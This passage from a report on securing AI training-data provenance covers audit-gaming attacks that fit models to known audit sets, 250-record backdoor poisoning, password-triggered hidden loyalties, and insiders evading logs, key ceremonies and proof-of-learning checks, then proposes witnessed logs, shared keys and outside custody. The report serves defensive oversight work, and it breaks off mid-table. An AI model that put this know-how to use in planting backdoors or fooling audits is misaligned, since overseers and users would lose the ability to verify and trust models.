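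In experiments on public benchmark datasets, this attack produced models with more than 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data from the same source. A similar attack on fairness produced models that treated two groups almost identically in the audit and almost as differently as possible afterwards. Comparing the training data with the audit data did not reliably expose the attack, because the attacker could add more copies of the audit cases until standard statistical tests found no difference. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary, so the experiments don't show that the attack would work as well on a large language model.

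Luck and colleagues then looked at nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable outright. The other three lacked the detail needed to be sure, but their designers had suggested using public datasets, which a dishonest company could study in advance. The cryptography was sound in all of these cases, but it proved a fact about one set of questions, which people could easily mistake for a fact about the model.

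The solution is to change the order. First the company commits to the model, then the auditor draws fresh test cases at random, and only then does the company prove how the model performs on them. For an accuracy audit with n cases and a margin of δ, Luck and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, this is about 0.0007. An auditor who wanted an error rate of at most 5% would pass any model with a measured error rate of 7% or less, and could be confident that a model with a true error rate above 9% would fail. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of cases the auditor draws, so it offers little protection against a loyalty that is triggered by a password.

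The same order matters when an auditor inspects training records. Imagine that an insider trains a model on 250 poisoned records and afterwards replaces the stored copies with harmless ones. The replacements won't match the tree, so opening any of them exposes the fraud. (The number is not arbitrary: Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training, in models of up to 13 billion parameters.) If the insider knows which records the auditor will open, he can put the poison elsewhere. If the auditor picks s records at random after the company has published the root, the chance of missing all 250 among a million is about

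(1 − 250/1,000,000)^s

Opening 1,000 records would catch the fraud 22% of the time, and opening 10,000 would catch it 92% of the time. An auditor with full access should check every record, since hashing 8 GB takes less than a minute on an ordinary computer.

Changing the order doesn't help when the problem is the company's choice of data. Luck and colleagues give the example of a scheme for proving that training protected people's privacy. The company can defeat it by including several copies of one person's data, and no choice of test questions prevents this. The researchers suggest each person could sign their own record, so the company could prove it had used only one per person, but they leave the practical details to future work. Post-training data has the same weakness, because the company always chooses it.

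### From timestamps to transparency logs

A company that publishes a root on its own website can later replace it and deny having published anything else. Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) addresses this kind of problem. It proposes ways to prove when a document existed, even if the timestamping service is dishonest. In one scheme, the service includes a hash of the previous customer's timestamp in each new one, so to backdate a document it would have to change timestamps that other customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta later founded a company that printed a hash of its records in the *New York Times* every week. Nobody could alter the copies in thousands of homes and libraries, and all the readers saw the same value.

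Simple hash chains are still popular because they take little compute. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that chains together the steps of an AI-assisted decision. Recording an event took 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event, and the check detected the change every time. But he acknowledges that his chain has the same weakness as the one from Ojewale and colleagues, and he too leaves outside anchoring for future work.

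When a log is a long chain, an outsider may have to go through every entry between two points to check that they belong to the same history. Crosby and Wallach addressed this in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) by arranging the log as a tree. They estimated that proving an event is in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB with a classic chain, while their prototype needed 3 KB. Certificate Transparency uses almost the same tree.

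Certificate Transparency addresses a problem similar to that of an insider with approval rights. Browsers trust a few hundred organisations, called certificate authorities, to confirm which encryption key belongs to which website. A careless or corrupt authority could issue a certificate for someone else's site. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes the original design, in which anyone can submit a certificate to a public log. The log operator immediately returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. At regular intervals, the operator adds the new entries to the tree and signs a "tree head", which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. Browsers reject any certificate without a signed promise, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

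An outsider can check that the operator has only added to the log by asking for a consistency proof between an old tree head and a new one. Suppose she saved the tree head when the log in the diagram had four entries and its root was k. When the log has grown to seven entries, the operator sends her one hash, l. She calculates H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l), and if the result is the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. A proof from six entries to seven needs three hashes, i, j and k. She combines k with i to get the old root, then combines i with j to get l, and k with l to get the new root. The proof never needs more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. A log with 1,025 entries, one for each of the 25 files and 1,000 updates in the running example, would need at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

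Laurie and colleagues point out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any binary data, not only certificates, given a rule for what to accept. IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) uses a similar tree for the keys in encrypted messaging. A company could log the root and manifest of each training file, and program its training system to refuse any file without a valid inclusion proof, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Certificate logs accept only certificates that lead back to a recognised authority, and they store the whole chain of signatures so that no authority can avoid responsibility. A log of training data could likewise refuse any entry that lacks the required approvals.

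But a website's owner can recognise a certificate she never requested and has every reason to look for it, whereas nobody is in that position with a poisoned dataset. The entries would also be commitments, to protect the company's data, so the public could see what day the company had added something, but not what it had added. Publishing the log therefore helps to stop the history from being changed, but the company still needs auditors who can open the entries and know what to look for.

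### Split views, witnesses and a deleted entry

A dishonest operator can also show different versions of the log to different parties, which is called a split view. For example, a chief executive might want to train on file D without a regulator finding out. The training system rejects unlogged files, so the company gives it a log in which entry 900 is file D, but gives the regulator a log in which entry 900 is a harmless file of translation exercises. Both versions are append-only and have valid signatures, so every inclusion proof and consistency proof succeeds.

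The two documents on Certificate Transparency treat this attack differently. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues described the logs as "untrusted" and argued that people could detect a split view efficiently by comparing roots. In Version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues warn that a log can evade the checks by showing different people different views, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until someone provides a further safeguard. The two positions are compatible, because comparing roots exposes a split view but somebody has to compare them. If the regulator and the training system compare tree heads, they will find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the company, which is conclusive evidence of fraud. The 2013 document forbids operators to put conditions on sharing data from the log, and a company's contract with its auditors should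 not stop them from showing each other the tree heads they have received.

Witnesses routinely compare the company's tree heads. Each witness keeps the last tree head it signed. When the company presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof succeeds. The training system and the regulator accept only tree heads with enough countersignatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and a tree head needs four countersignatures. Two conflicting versions would need eight, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. In general, with n witnesses and a threshold of t, the company would have to corrupt at least 2t − n witnesses. Witnesses see only hashes, so a university or even a competitor could serve as a witness without learning anything about the data.

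A small example shows how a witness catches a deletion. On Monday, the company's log has the four entries 0 to 3, and a witness countersigns the tree head with root k. Entry 2 is the approval of a dataset that the chief executive later regrets. By Wednesday the log has seven entries. The chief executive has someone delete entry 2, rebuild the tree from the other six and sign it with the company's real key. The first four hashes in the bottom row are now a, b, d and e, so the node above them is no longer k but

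k′ = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ H(0x01 ‖ d ‖ e))

Anyone who looks only at the new log will find nothing wrong, but the witness asks for proof that the six-entry log extends the four-entry one. The company would have to supply a hash x such that H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ x) equals the new root. The new root comes from k′, so finding such an x would mean finding two inputs with the same hash. Without this proof, the witness refuses to sign, and its copy of Monday's tree head, signed by the company, shows that the company has changed the log's history.

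The company could, however, have dropped entry 6, which it added on Wednesday morning, and still proved consistency with Monday's tree head, because no witness had countersigned a tree head that included the entry. An entry is protected from removal only after the next countersignature. If the company presented a tree head every hour, about two updates in the running example would be unprotected at any time. A signed promise like those that certificate logs issue would help, because the employee who submitted entry 6 could keep the promise and later demand an inclusion proof.

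Timestamps from an outside service are simpler to arrange, since the service only has to sign a hash and the current time. They work well against a history invented afterwards. If the company's leaders build a false log in November and date it to March, they can sign it with the company's key, but they can't get a March timestamp for its root. But timestamps don't rule out a split view. The company could get timestamps for two versions of the log every day, or for ten versions of a manifest, and years later produce only the most convenient one. So the company should use witnesses to ensure there is only one history, and can add timestamps as independent evidence of when each part of it existed.

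### Write-once storage and blockchains

To protect training data from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can alter, such as write-once drives or blockchain-based systems. They would combine this with regular re-hashing and a rule that several people must authorise any change to a dataset.

Write-once storage keeps the data itself, unlike a log of hashes. A witness with a root can prove that a record has changed but can't recover the original, which a write-once drive still holds. However, outsiders have to trust whoever controls the drive. An executive could have someone copy everything except file D to a new write-once drive and destroy the old one, and the new drive would be just as resistant to alteration. If the company had earlier published a root covering the old drive's contents, an auditor would notice the substitution.

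A blockchain is a list of entries that many computers store and agree on. On a large public blockchain, no single company can rewrite an old entry and everyone sees the same history, so it can replace the newspaper. Storing 808 GB there would be impractical, so the company would post only roots. Xu and colleagues propose this as a later extension of their ledger. A private blockchain is much less useful when the suspects are the company's leaders, because if the company runs all the computers, they can order staff to rewrite every copy.

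| Method | What it adds | What the company's leaders could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log with no outside checks | Exposes careless edits | Rebuild the whole log and sign it again |
| Write-once drive | Preserves the data itself | Replace or destroy the drive |
| Private blockchain | Several copies that must agree | Rewrite all the copies |
| Public blockchain | A history that nobody can rewrite | Post two versions from different accounts and reveal one |
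| Log with outside witnesses | One history that several known parties have checked | Corrupt enough of the witnesses |

The best combination for a provenance record seems to be write-once storage for the data and a witnessed log for the roots. A public blockchain could be an additional anchor, but it would add little to what five independent witnesses already provide. The reliability of all these measures also depends on who holds the signing keys, since a thief with the log's key could sign false tree heads in the company's name.

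### False entries and missing ones

All of these methods protect an entry only after someone makes it, so they can't detect one that was false from the start. If a manager describes a poisoned dataset as "translation exercises, batch 12" and two colleagues approve it without looking, the log will preserve the false description. The hashes will match, the witnesses will countersign, and an auditor will later be able to prove only that the description hasn't changed. Nakrani explicitly assumes that people record events honestly, and in all 2,000 of his trials he altered an event only after the software had recorded it.

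A witnessed log also contains only what someone entered, so, like a signed manifest, it can't reveal an unlisted file D. More witnesses would not help, because they compare one tree head with the next and don't observe the training run. Xu and colleagues accept the same limit for their ledger, which protects the integrity of the records but doesn't prove that training took place as described.

The best partial remedy at this stage is to require the training system to reject any file without an inclusion proof against a witnessed tree head. To use file D, an insider would then have to either log it, where an auditor might open it, or bypass the check. An engineer on the data team might find the check difficult to bypass, but the people who administer the training system could turn it off for one run, and the log would look the same.

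## Who holds the keys and the copies

If an administrator can turn off the inclusion check for one run, signatures can't remove that power over the record. The company can divide most of the other powers between people if it treats signing entries, running the log, reading the underlying data and authorising deployment as separate jobs.

### Four powers and six possible holders

Whoever signs an entry vouches for one file, as the two approvers of demos-017 did in the manifest entry above. The log's operator uses a different key to sign tree heads and doesn't need to know what any file contains. Reading the data requires access to the storage and the salts, but no signing key. The system that runs the model for customers should load only weights whose hash has the required approvals, so the people who give those approvals decide which model the public gets.

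Confusing the power to sign with the power to read can make an outside auditor's role look stronger than it is. Suppose a company gives an auditor a signing key but no access to the files. She sees only descriptions, so she would have no reason to reject a batch labeled "translation exercises, batch 12" even if it contained a poisoned file. If she can read all the files but has no key, she may find the poisoned file and still be unable to stop the release.

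| Holder | Abuse that becomes possible | Delay or leak risked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Approve their own poisoned data, or a friend's | Little delay, but many people can copy the data |
| Security team | Drop entries before a witness countersigns, or sign in through other people's accounts | Slow approvals from staff who don't know the data |
| Executives | Order staff to sign, then release a model nobody else has checked | Little delay; leaks are hard to investigate |
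| Board | Approve whatever the chief executive presents | Weeks between meetings |
| Outside auditor | Overlook problems to keep a client | Days per approval, and a second place for thieves to attack |
| Regulator | Hold up a release for political reasons, or demand a loyalty of its own | Possibly the longest delays, and disclosure through public-records requests |

Engineers are the natural people to sign entries because they know what the files contain, but one of them may be the attacker. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) cites a report that ByteDance fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training. Requiring a second signature from a different team limits what one engineer can do. The security team can run the log, since witnesses check its tree heads. An outside auditor probably helps most by reading the data, and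 a regulator by having the right to demand it.

Authority over deployment is harder to assign. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each release, with an independent check that the deployed model matches an approved checkpoint. They would also log who approved the release, what testing took place and how the model should behave. If one of the approvers is an outsider, the chief executive can't release a model alone, but a dangerous fault may stay in service while the company waits for a signature. A reasonable compromise is to let insiders withdraw a model or return to an earlier approved version on their own, and to require the outsider's approval only for new weights.

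### Hardware modules and ten-minute keys

Keys kept in ordinary files leak easily. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which might have let a stranger upload a model under someone else's name. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs with it internally, so the key never has to leave the device. A thief then has to steal or misuse the device instead of just copying a file. But the module will sign anything an authorised user gives it, so it protects the company from thieves much better than it protects the public from a chief executive who can order that user to sign.

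Sigstore, a project that developers of open-source software use to sign their releases, avoids long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The developer's computer creates a new pair of keys.
2. She logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which gives her a token.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate linking the new public key to her identity. The certificate typically lasts about ten minutes.
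4. She signs the file's hash and sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public append-only log, which returns an inclusion proof. She never needs the private key again.

This means an auditor has to trust the identity provider, because the signature now shows that the provider authenticated a login. Inside a company, the provider may be the company's own IT department. An executive could have an administrator reset an engineer's password, log in as her and approve a dataset, and the signature would be valid. Rekor would record it, but as with Certificate Transparency, false signatures aren't prevented and are detected only if someone monitors the log. So a service outside the company should notify each signer, at an address the company doesn't control, whenever a signature appears in her name.

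A public log also shows who signed and when, which a company may want to hide. The company could run a private copy of Sigstore, but its own staff would then operate both the certificate authority and the log. It would again need outside witnesses, who would not notice a certificate issued to an impostor.

Meiklejohn and colleagues applied Sigstore to models. Their software hashes all the files in a model's directory and signs the result. This took 32 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B (2.3 TB) on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and all but about 0.6 seconds of that was spent hashing. A 2 TB checkpoint in the running example would take roughly half an hour, so signing all twenty retained checkpoints would take about ten hours of machine time, which is small compared with the training itself.

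The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has made the signature format into a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used the standard to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes work to build the standard into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face supports an older method, in which publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but fewer than 2% of its models used it, according to research that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite.

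A valid OpenSSF signature can mean different things. According to OpenSSF, the project's software accepts Sigstore identities, self-signed certificates and ordinary key pairs, and packages them all in the same format. With a self-signed certificate, only the signer has vouched for the signer's identity. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model enters the identity and login provider she expects. An auditor therefore needs a list of who should have signed, and she should not get it from the person she suspects.

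### Replacing and revoking keys

Any key that lasts longer than ten minutes will eventually need replacing. In a planned rotation, the holder uses the old key to sign a statement naming the new one, and the company adds the statement to the log. Auditors keep the old public key to check old entries.

A company revokes a key when someone has stolen or misused it. Suppose a thief copies an approver's key in March and the company discovers this in June. Most of the key's signatures are genuine, so the company can't just reject them all. It can settle most cases using the order of the witnessed log, but not the dates inside the signed files, which the thief can fake. An approval stands if witnesses countersigned a tree head containing it before the theft. The company has to review everything logged after that, and should refuse any new entry signed with the key.

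Leaders could also abuse this procedure. They might revoke the key of an engineer who refuses to approve a dataset, or claim that a thief used a stolen key to make an approval they now find embarrassing. In both cases, the log should keep the original entry and add the revocation and the reason for it. Revoking a key should also require signatures from more than one person, including an outsider. An emergency suspension can be quicker if it expires after a few days unless the outsider confirms it.

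Sigstore largely avoids revoking certificates because each key works for only ten minutes, so a stolen one is soon useless. But someone still has to close an approver's account when she leaves the company, and that person can probably open new accounts too.

### Three signatures out of five

The simplest way to share a power is to give five people a key each and accept an action only when three of them have signed. A threshold signature does this with a single public key, for which each person holds a share of the private key. Shamir published the basic idea, secret sharing, in 1979. To share a secret among five people so that any three can recover it, choose a curve whose value at zero is the secret, for example

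f(x) = 11 + 4x + 2x²

The secret is 11, and the five shares are f(1) = 17, f(2) = 27, f(3) = 41, f(4) = 59 and f(5) = 81. The first three holders can recover it by calculating

3 × 17 − 3 × 27 + 41 = 11

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Two holders together learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a curve that passes through their two points. Real schemes use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a large prime. In a threshold signature, the holders never reassemble the private key. Each uses her share to make a partial signature, and a program combines three of these into one signature that passes an ordinary check.

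If the company creates the private key and then divides it, someone, including a company leader, could keep a copy of the whole key and sign alone indefinitely. The five holders should instead run a protocol that generates their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists anywhere.

Five separate signatures are probably better than a threshold signature for approving data, because an auditor investigating a poisoned file wants to know exactly who approved it. A threshold signature generally looks the same whichever three people made it. Threshold signatures suit cases where the verifying software can handle only one key.

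With either method, who holds the keys matters more than how many signatures are required. If the chief executive can command three of the five holders, leadership can sign alone, and the two outsiders' signatures are unnecessary. If the company moves one of those three keys outside, leadership needs at least one outsider to sign. However, the three outsiders can then sign without the company, or block it by refusing together. Raising the threshold to four prevents either side from signing alone.

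The table compares these arrangements. The last column is calculated over 1,000 requests, assuming that the insiders always respond and that each outsider independently fails to respond 5% of the time.

| Keys inside / outside | Signatures needed | Outsiders that leadership needs | Outside refusals that block | Can outsiders sign alone? | Requests blocked by absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 2 | 3 | 0 | Cannot block | No | 0 |
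| 2 / 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 3 / 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | No | 2.5 |
| 2 / 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No | 7 |

The estimate of a few blocked requests in a thousand is optimistic because it assumes that outsiders are unavailable independently of one another. Outsiders in one time zone are all asleep at once, and a run that needs a new root every 29 minutes can't wait until morning. Outsiders might also refuse for bad reasons, such as a quarrel over fees or a wish to help a rival. It would therefore be sensible to require human approval only for rare decisions, such as releasing a model, replacing a key or granting an exception, and to let software handle the routine ones.

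The holder of an "outside" key should also be someone the company's leaders can't dismiss or command. An employee of a subsidiary doesn't qualify, and a consultant who gets most of her income from the company is a doubtful case. How well real outsiders would resist pressure is a separate problem.

### The DNSSEC root key ceremony

The internet already depends on one key with shared custody. The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. These signatures lead back to a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, operates this key in front of witnesses.

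Preparation begins a month or two before each ceremony. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign draws up a file of the public keys it wants signed for the next calendar quarter and sends it to IANA. Separate organisations therefore request and provide the signature.

The DNSSEC root key stays inside hardware security modules. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a community witness explains that these devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. Activating a module takes any three of seven smart cards, according to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*. The cards are kept in deposit boxes inside one of the ceremony room's two safes. Two people open the safes, and each box opens with two keys, one held by the ceremony's administrator and the other by a volunteer known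 as a crypto officer. A third-party auditor watches, and IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs (*DNSSEC Information*).

The volunteers come from many countries, and some have served for more than a decade. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists Frederico Neves of Brazil as an officer at the eastern site from 2010 to 2024, and Gaurab Upadhaya of Nepal from 2010 to 2023. IANA replaces departing officers at a ceremony, in front of the other witnesses. It replaced one in October 2024 and two in February 2025, according to its *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

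IANA usually needs only four ceremonies a year because the root key signs other keys, which Verisign then uses for three months of daily signing. An AI company could copy this arrangement. A quorum including outsiders would meet every quarter to certify a working key for the log, and that key would sign the 1,000 roots in the running example without further meetings. Leaders who controlled the working key could misuse it until the next ceremony, though witnesses would still stop them from showing different histories to different people. The company could also hold a ceremony for each new model release.

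The comparison has limits. Three cards activate a module that contains the whole key, so this is controlled access to one key, not a threshold signature. The volunteers attest that the right people signed the right file, which they can see for themselves, and anyone on the internet can later check the result. A dataset's approvers would instead be vouching for confidential content that the public can't check, and they could follow the procedure perfectly and still sign a poisoned file.

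### Outside copies of the data and weights

Keys determine who can add to the record. An auditor may also need the data itself, which can't be recovered from a hash if an executive deletes it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping several copies in separate places. This protects well against fires and outside attackers, but executives who control every site can have all the copies deleted, so someone else has to hold at least one.

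The other argument for an outside copy is that auditors' tools may improve. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects the most carefully disguised poisoned data, such as Phantom Transfer. An auditor in 2030 might have one, but could use it on the 2026 data only if that data still exists. They also say that examining a model's weights can often reveal backdoors that testing its answers misses, which is a reason to keep checkpoints as well as text.

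There are serious objections to letting an outside custodian hold copies, especially of the weights. A thief who steals the final checkpoint has the whole product, and an auditing firm or university may have weaker security than the company. The training text is less immediately useful to a thief, but it would show competitors how the company trains its models, and it may include users' private conversations. When the company deletes a conversation at a user's request, the custodian has to delete its copy too, which gives the company's leaders another excuse to remove evidence.

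A company can encrypt its files and give them to an outside custodian, who can't read them but can keep the company from destroying them. All the text in the running example would fit on one ordinary drive. Five other people each hold a share of the decryption key, and any three shares are enough to decrypt the files. If the company's leaders control at most two of the share-holders, they can't block a later investigation by refusing to decrypt, though three outside share-holders acting together could leak everything.

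A dishonest company might deposit random bytes instead, which look the same as an encrypted file. Someone therefore has to open a sample of the files and compare it with the published roots. If 50 of the 1,025 files were junk, opening 60 at random would expose this about 95% of the time. If only one file were junk, the same test would find it about 6% of the time. Sampling would probably miss an attacker's single poisoned file, so it would be better to check all the files in a secure room at the time of deposit.

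Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a design that lets a company prove whether a particular item is in its training data without handing the data over. The sorted tree described earlier also allows this, but the proofs in this design reveal nothing about neighbouring records. The company uses a secret key to calculate an unpredictable position for each item, and it can prove that it calculated the position correctly. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds to make or check.

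This would suit an author who wants to know whether a company trained on her book. It is much less useful for finding a secret loyalty, because the auditor has to name the exact item she is looking for. The company also needs to keep the data and the secret key, so it could avoid answering by claiming to have lost either one. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment doesn't rule out off-the-record data either. Proofs of this kind therefore can't replace an outside copy when the auditor is looking for a hidden loyalty.

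Keeping an encrypted copy of the text outside the company seems worth the risk when the company's leaders are possible suspects. The case for exporting weights is weaker. The company could instead keep the starting checkpoint and the released weights in its own building, on storage that opens only with an outsider's key, and let auditors examine them there. Leaders could still destroy the storage, but not secretly, and the destruction would be evidence.

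### What brokers must do with their records

American securities law offers a precedent for preserving records that a company's leaders might want to destroy. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves. The rule used to require them to keep any electronic records in write-once storage. Under changes the SEC adopted in October 2022, described in its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a firm may instead use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it, if applicable. The system must be able to recreate the original record.

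The rule also covers firms that won't cooperate. Before the changes, every firm with electronic records had to appoint an outside party who could access and download them. That party promised to give regulators the records on request, and to provide access to them if the firm did not, according to *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. A firm can now appoint one of its own executive officers instead. The officer may appoint up to two employees as substitutes and up to three specialists to help.

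For a provenance record, the old arrangement, which relies on an outside party, is much better. The executive option probably works when a broker has only been slow to answer a letter, but here the executive who must hand over the evidence may be the suspect or report to the suspect. An AI company that copied the rule should therefore choose the outside party.

The rule for cloud providers also lets a provider sign a lighter undertaking, promising to help regulators within its ability and not to obstruct them, but only if the broker can reach its own records without the provider's help. If the broker alone holds the decryption keys, the provider may be able to supply only unreadable files. An AI company's custodian would have the same problem, so the people who hold shares of the decryption key also need a duty to cooperate. The cloud provider must also help a court-appointed trustee if the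 broker fails. An AI company could go bankrupt while its models were still in use, so its contract with a custodian should cover that case.

### Who can demand the record

As of late 2026, none of the main AI laws and pledges appears to require a developer to publish or deposit a cryptographic commitment to its training data. Some would still help an outsider see a record that a company chose to keep.

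The European Union has the broadest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the type and provenance of their training data, how they curated it and how many data points they used. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand this documentation and further information, run its own evaluations of a model, and fine a company that refuses. But the developer writes the documentation and could leave a file out. If the developer later rewrote the documentation, the Commission would have no earlier hash to compare it with.

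In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers that build the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Similar laws in California and New York don't require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result.

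This auditor could read a provenance record but might not be able to keep any of it, because the developer may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the audit provisions don't require it to keep the training data. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted report. The law exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests, which reduces one of the risks of involving a regulator.

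The audit tests whether the developer has followed its published safety framework and the law's other duties in the same section. The framework has to cover protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by insiders or outsiders, but a chief executive could argue that a change he ordered was authorised. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, but a model that secretly obeys the developer's chief executive may not fit that definition. A developer could close much of this gap by describing its provenance record in the framework. An auditor would then have to check whether the developer had kept the record as promised, and a materially false statement about it would generally break the law.

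California has concentrated on the auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill regulates auditors' conduct but doesn't give them a right to any company's data. It bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for twelve months afterwards. The weaker rule matters when choosing an auditor to hold a key, because an auditor who hopes to join the company soon after the audit has a reason to favour it.

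The remaining commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It gives nobody a legal right to see training data. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators might make good key holders, because they would be on hand for urgent approvals and would understand what they were signing. But their access would depend on the company's consent unless it gave them a contract that its leaders couldn't cancel at will.

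## Re-running training to check the record

If an administrator has turned off the inclusion check and let file D into a run, an auditor could try to detect it by retraining the model on only the listed files and comparing the weights. But repeating every run in full would double the compute needed for training, and two runs on the same files rarely produce identical weights. Researchers have tried re-running only parts of the training and tolerating small differences, but an insider can exploit both compromises.

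### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic method. During training, the company saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next saved checkpoint. If the distance is below a set tolerance, she accepts that segment of the training. To save time, she re-runs only some segments, such as those where the weights changed most.

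Jia and colleagues designed this mainly for disputes over who owns a model. Someone who steals a model has no checkpoints from its training, and they argued that forging a convincing set would take at least as much computation as training honestly. They therefore assumed an attacker who wants to avoid the cost of training. But a company hiding file D has already paid for the training and would gladly pay more to conceal what went into it.

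The method turned out to be weak even for its original purpose. All seven researchers who proposed it later co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which describes ways to use little computation to forge records that pass the check. Nobody understands the random variation in training well enough to set a tolerance that accepts every honest segment and rejects every false one. A forger who knows how the auditor picks segments can also steer her towards the ones he wants her to check. She can prevent this by picking segments at random after the company has committed to its checkpoints, but the tolerance is harder to deal with. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust version will require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

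### Proof of training data

A provenance record needs evidence of exactly which data a run used, and not only that someone did the work. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a protocol that provides this a "proof of training data". Theirs works as follows:

1. The company hashes every record, joins the hashes together with a 32-bit number r of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed: s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ r).
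2. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the model's initial weights and the order of the data. The company sets aside the last records in that order as a validation set and doesn't train on them.
3. The company trains on the rest in the prescribed order and saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment.
4. The auditor receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints. She recalculates the seed and checks the initial weights and the order.
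5. For every segment, she draws about 1% of the records and tests whether the checkpoint shows signs of having just learned them. She also checks that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
6. She re-runs any suspicious segments, plus a few that she picks at random.

Because the seed depends on all the data, changing one label reshuffles the whole dataset. A company that trained on one dataset and wants to present another would need checkpoints that fit a completely different order. In post-training, the initial weights come from an earlier checkpoint, so the seed would fix only the order, and the auditor would compare the starting weights with the hash in the manifest. The number r lets an honest company run several experiments on the same data, but it also lets an insider choose among about four billion orders and pick one that puts certain records near the end. It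 would be safer to take r from an outside source after the company has committed to the data.

The test in step 5 relies on a model's tendency to memorise recent data. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts a record. Just after training on a record, a model usually predicts it slightly better than similar records it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a record d by a checkpoint W as

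M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

and look at how much it rises over a segment. For example, suppose that the average validation loss falls from 3.00 to 2.95 during a segment while the loss on one record falls from 3.02 to 2.85. Its memorisation rises from −0.02 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on it.

A single record is weak evidence, because memorisation of some validation records rises just as much by chance. The auditor therefore compares groups of records. She finds the 10% of validation records whose memorisation rose least and uses the highest rise among them as a cut-off. If the company trained on every record it claims, perhaps 1% of them will fall below that cut-off. If it skipped half, about 10% of the skipped records and 1% of the rest will fall below it, which is about 5.5% of all the claimed records. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 55%, an upper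 estimate of the share the company skipped.

### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also studied published checkpoints from the Pythia models, which have up to a billion parameters. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. The researchers simulated four kinds of cheating.

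| Deception | Simulation | Result |
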